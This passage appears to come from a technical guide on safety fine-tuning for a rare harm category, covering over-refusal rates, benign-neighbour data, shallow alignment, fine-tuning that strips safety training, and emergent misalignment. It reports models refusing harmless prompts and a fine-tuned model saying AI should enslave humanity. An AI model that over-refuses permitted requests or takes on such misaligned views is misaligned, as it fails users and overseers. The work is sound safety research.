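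The individual models' results are more informative than either correlation. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of harmful ones, while Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. So a model can do well on both measures or badly on both.

### Benign neighbours as training data

The main remedy for lexical overfitting is to train on harmful prompts together with harmless ones that resemble them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) measured how much this helps using its WildJailbreak dataset, which contains direct harmful requests, direct harmless requests, harmful requests disguised with jailbreak techniques, and harmless prompts that only look like jailbreaks. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on different parts of the dataset mixed with 300,000 general examples. The table shows rates in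 percent.

| Parts of WildJailbreak used | Harmful answers to jailbreaks | Refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts | Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| All four | 1.7 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Both harmful parts | 0.2 | 54.4 | 10.0 |
| Both direct parts | 57.5 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Direct harmful requests only | 58.2 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Without benign neighbours, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Adding them reduced this to 1.6% and raised the rate of harmful answers by only 1.5 percentage points.

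The problem barely showed up on XSTest, because its questions are short and plain. A developer who had tested only on XSTest would have seen 10.0% instead of 8.8% and concluded that nothing was wrong. Benign neighbours therefore have to match the harmful prompts in both form and subject, during testing as well as training. The 1.6% may be optimistic, because the jailbreak-like test prompts came from the same source as the training data.

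FalseReject applies the same idea to many more categories, with far fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues mixed 1,300 of its training examples, about 30 per category, with 12,000 general ones and used the mix to train several models that had no earlier safety training. Llama-3-8B gave acceptable answers to 64.7% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 44.6% when trained on general data alone. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share rose from 53.3% to 77.5%. Both models reached about 99% on FalseReject's own test prompts, but those resemble the training data. Neither model became less safe on four sets of harmful prompts.

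The scoring makes this method look better than it is, because careful partial help counts as a success on both harmless and harmful prompts. A model that gave only careful partial help would score 100% on both. Still, the figure of about 30 neighbours per category is encouraging for a developer with a small budget.

### A worked example: cruelty to animals

Crimes against animals were among the categories with few prompts in the test sets that Xie and colleagues merged. A developer adding this category could start with examples like these:

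| Prompt | Kind | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| How can I poison my neighbour's dog without getting caught? | Harmful | Declines, says why, and offers help with the underlying problem, such as making a noise complaint |
| Plan a dog fight that I can hold in my barn. | Harmful | Declines and briefly says why |
| Which garden plants are poisonous to dogs? | Benign neighbour | Lists common ones and the symptoms to look for |
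| My dog just ate rat poison. What do I do? | Benign neighbour | Says to call a vet or an animal poison line at once, and what to tell them |
| What are the signs that someone is running dog fights? | Benign neighbour | Describes the signs and explains how to report them |
| How do I get rid of the stray cats in my yard? | Partial help | Suggests harmless deterrents and a local shelter, and warns against traps or poison that would hurt the cats |
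| How many of my sleeping pills will keep my dog quiet on a flight? | Partial help | Gives no dose, explains the danger, and suggests asking a vet and getting the dog used to its crate |

The word "poison" and the topic of dog fights appear in both the harmful and the harmless prompts. Suppose instead that 20 of 30 harmful prompts mentioned poison and no harmless prompt did. The word would then predict a refusal perfectly. If the developer added 20 harmless prompts that mention poison, the word would predict a refusal only half the time, and the model would have to use the rest of the prompt. The same applies to length, tone and grammar. For example, if all the harmful prompts are commands and all the harmless ones are questions, the model can learn to refuse commands.

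WildJailbreak used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in training, which is a reasonable starting point. Each harmful prompt should be in the same set, training or test, as its neighbours. Prompts that call for partial help need a judge with at least three labels (refusal, partial help and full help), because a judge that only detects refusals would give a reckless dose and a careful explanation the same label.

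### Explaining instead of refusing

A stock refusal is the same whatever the user asked, so it teaches the model nothing about why one request is acceptable and another isn't. Each FalseReject answer separates the safe and unsafe readings of the prompt, answers the safe one in detail, explains the concern about the unsafe one, and closes with a short summary and a caution. This format suits the question about stray cats, but it would be tiresome for the one about garden plants. It would be dangerous when a dog has just eaten poison, because the owner needs a phone number first.

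*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared ordinary SFT with SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is harmful. Both used the same mix of 16,000 general and 4,000 safety prompts. The table shows the percentage of over-refusals on XSTest and of harmful answers on WildJailbreak.

| Model | Over-refusal, ordinary | Over-refusal, with reasons | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, with reasons |
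|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.6 | 42.8 | 47.8 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.0 | 0.8 | 44.2 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.4 | 24.0 | 35.3 | 36.6 |

Adding reasons cut over-refusal substantially in all three models and had little effect on harmful answers. But Nguyen and colleagues detected over-refusal by searching for stock phrases, which a model that explains itself before declining may not use. The true improvement could therefore be smaller, especially for Gemma, whose measured over-refusal rate was surprisingly low at 0.8%.

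### Refusals that last only a few words

A refusal can also depend too heavily on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow alignment. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ is a product:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token and $h_{>1}$ is everything after it. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. The model then almost never starts a harmful answer, but if it does start one, nothing stops it from finishing.

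Ordinary safety data encourages this shortcut. People who write demonstrations don't start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to HEx-PHI prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers gave the version without safety training a refusal phrase to start from, its harmful response rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A few opening words therefore produced most of the reduction in harmful responses that safety training achieves.

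To detect the problem, Qi and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of models with and without safety training at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. The chat model went on to produce harm in 42% of cases after five harmful tokens and in 57% after 40.

As a remedy, they trained the model on 256 "recovery examples", in which the answer begins harmfully, then stops and refuses. Half of the time, they used an ordinary refusal instead, to preserve the model's ability to give those. They also mixed in ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers. The rates fell from 42–57% to 3–5%, and the model's general quality dropped only slightly.

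Recovery examples are hard to produce for a rare category because they contain harmful text, which may be scarce, upsetting or illegal. A developer could instead write them for common categories. It seems plausible that the model would then recover in the rare category too, since recovering isn't specific to a subject, but this needs testing.

Later work offers ways to deepen alignment with less such text, or none. Kumar and colleagues' staged training used the same preference pairs as standard DPO but suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that training on explanatory answers changed Gemma and Llama models well beyond the first five tokens, and more than those models' official safety training did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer continues. If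 so, training only needs to teach the model to use that signal to stop.

Training can teach a model to recover from overcautious reasoning as well as unsafe reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a misleading start to the model's reasoning for half of the training prompts. The start is unsafe for harmful prompts and overcautious for harmless ones, so the model practises correcting both mistakes.

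Shallow alignment also helps explain why later fine-tuning can so easily undo safety training. After six training steps on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful response rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues countered this by multiplying the gradient for each token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

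where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original safety-trained model and $\beta_t$ sets how tightly training must stick to it. They used $\beta_t = 2$ for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 after that. Once fine-tuning has made a token ten times as probable as it originally was, its weight is 0.02 with the strict setting and 0.89 with the loose one. In full runs on harmful examples, this cut the final rate from 88.9% to 4.6%. It lowered accuracy on maths problems from 41.7% to 37.4% when the model trained on those instead.

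Refusals can also fail when a request is worded differently from the training examples, so the test set should include phrasings that the training data lacks, as well as other languages. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused no medical questions in English or German, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. With 400 questions per language, those are only six and eight refusals. The questions were also harmless, so the results don't show whether a refusal learned in English protects against a rare harm in Zulu. A developer can test that by having Zulu speakers translate the test prompts.

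### Memorised examples

With 40 demonstrations and dozens of passes, a model can memorize the answers. A loss of 0.02 per token means the model would reproduce a 100-token answer word for word with a probability of about $e^{-2}$, or 14%. At a loss of 1.0 per token, the probability is $e^{-100}$. Very low training loss on long, varied answers is a warning sign. Low loss on a stock refusal means little, because the model is supposed to learn those words.

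A developer can detect overfitting by comparing the training loss with the loss on held-out prompts from the same category. While both fall, the model is learning something general, but once the held-out loss levels off or rises as the training loss keeps falling, further passes mostly add memorisation. The developer should also measure the harmful response rate on the held-out prompts, because the loss can rise when the model becomes less likely to give one particular good answer, even if it still gives other good ones.

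No one seems to have published a measurement of memorisation for a single harm category. The closest is a control run by Peng and colleagues, whose guard model let through far more attacks after training on repeated prompts than after training on varied ones. The repeated prompts also lacked variety, as examples from a rare category usually do.

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. The developer saves a copy of the model every few steps and keeps the last one saved before results on new prompts stop improving. This uses up some scarce prompts, because prompts used to choose the copy can't also give an unbiased final score.

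Testing on a small set of prompts can also lead the developer to choose the wrong copy of the model. Suppose ten saved copies all have a true harmful response rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 30 prompts. If the errors were independent, there would be a 35% chance that at least one copy showed no failures. It is safer to pick the earliest copy at which the curve flattens than the one with the best single score. The developer should then test that copy on fresh prompts.

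If results on new prompts stop improving while the harmful response rate is still too high, early stopping won't be enough, and the developer needs more varied examples.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In a 2025 preprint, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical reflections, for example, it answered that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including one from Alibaba (Nature Asia, 2026).

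Training data can cause emergent misalignment without looking harmful. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) lists earlier experiments that produced it with sequences of "evil" numbers and even with unpopular tastes in art.

There are several possible explanations for why training on narrow examples can make a model misbehave more broadly. One is that the model forgets its safety training. This can't fully explain the effect, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it about equally strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Another explanation is that the training strengthens a malicious persona that the model can already imitate. A third is that becoming bad in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming bad at only one task. The last two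 are compatible, since strengthening an existing persona would take only a small change.

The size of the effect varies a lot. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) took models trained on misaligned examples in medicine, finance or sports and tested them with 168 prompts about other subjects. Between 27% and 35% of their answers were misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. But Kaczér and colleagues cite work that produced it reliably in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, so the effect doesn't require a large model. The choice of training data and test questions probably matters as much as model size.

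The training answers in these experiments were mostly bad, while safety data is supposed to contain good ones, so the experiments do not show that narrow safety data is dangerous. Del Pinal and colleagues found the opposite effect, emergent alignment, when they trained on good answers about harassment. As a control, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also trains a model on the same prompts with good answers for 12 of its 13 harmful datasets, so any difference between the two models comes from the answers and not from the narrow subject.

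The experiments give developers another reason to check every answer in a small category, because bad ones could affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. Training on good answers isn't completely safe either. Kaczér and colleagues note that harmless data can produce a much weaker form of the effect.

Before and after training a model on a rare harm category, a developer can ask it several hundred general questions, including ones about its values, everyday advice and other harm categories. Comparing the answers can show whether the training changed the model's behavior outside the rare category, which tests of that category alone would miss.

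### Keeping the change narrow

Mixing in general data is the easiest way to limit side effects, but the choice of data matters. Kaczér and colleagues deliberately trained several misaligned models and compared how well they and an aligned model predicted each answer in a general dataset. An example's score is

$$s = \frac{\bar{L}_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

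where $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of the misaligned models, $L_{\text{aligned}}$ is the loss of the aligned one, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Losses of 1.2 and 0.8 give a score of about 0.5, and losses of 2.2 and 2.0 give 0.1. A high score means that a misaligned model would be unlikely to write the answer, so training on it pulls against misalignment.

Randomly chosen general data had only a moderate effect and made answers less coherent. High-scoring data worked better, but much of it consisted of refusals, which also made answers incoherent. The best method kept the high-scoring examples and removed the refusals. A developer who wants to protect a model's character should therefore mix in good answers to ordinary questions, not just more refusals.

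Adding more general data makes training more expensive. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), general data made up between 1% and 33% of the mix, and reaching 33% required increasing the total number of examples by half. For a developer with 40 examples in a rare category, adding even several hundred general ones would cost almost nothing.

Another option is to penalise the new model when its predictions differ from the original's, as the KL term in many training methods does. This penalty prevented emergent misalignment in these experiments, but it also stopped the model from learning an arithmetic task that required unfamiliar behaviour. It may also stop the model from learning a rare category if the model must respond in a way it never has before.

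Early stopping also helps. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training before that point avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. When intermediate copies of the model weren't available, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that early stopping removed the misalignment in one model and only suppressed it in another.

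In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no run that was clearly better aligned at the same training loss. Slower training may therefore help mainly because the model fits the narrow data less closely.

A developer can cause similar side effects while fixing over-refusal. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained models to stop refusing requests about one concept, and they also refused less in other safety areas. Adding data from the affected areas largely restored those refusals, while the models still refused less on the chosen concept. After training a model to answer more questions about computer security, for example, a developer should therefore retest harmful prompts in every other category, including the rare ones.
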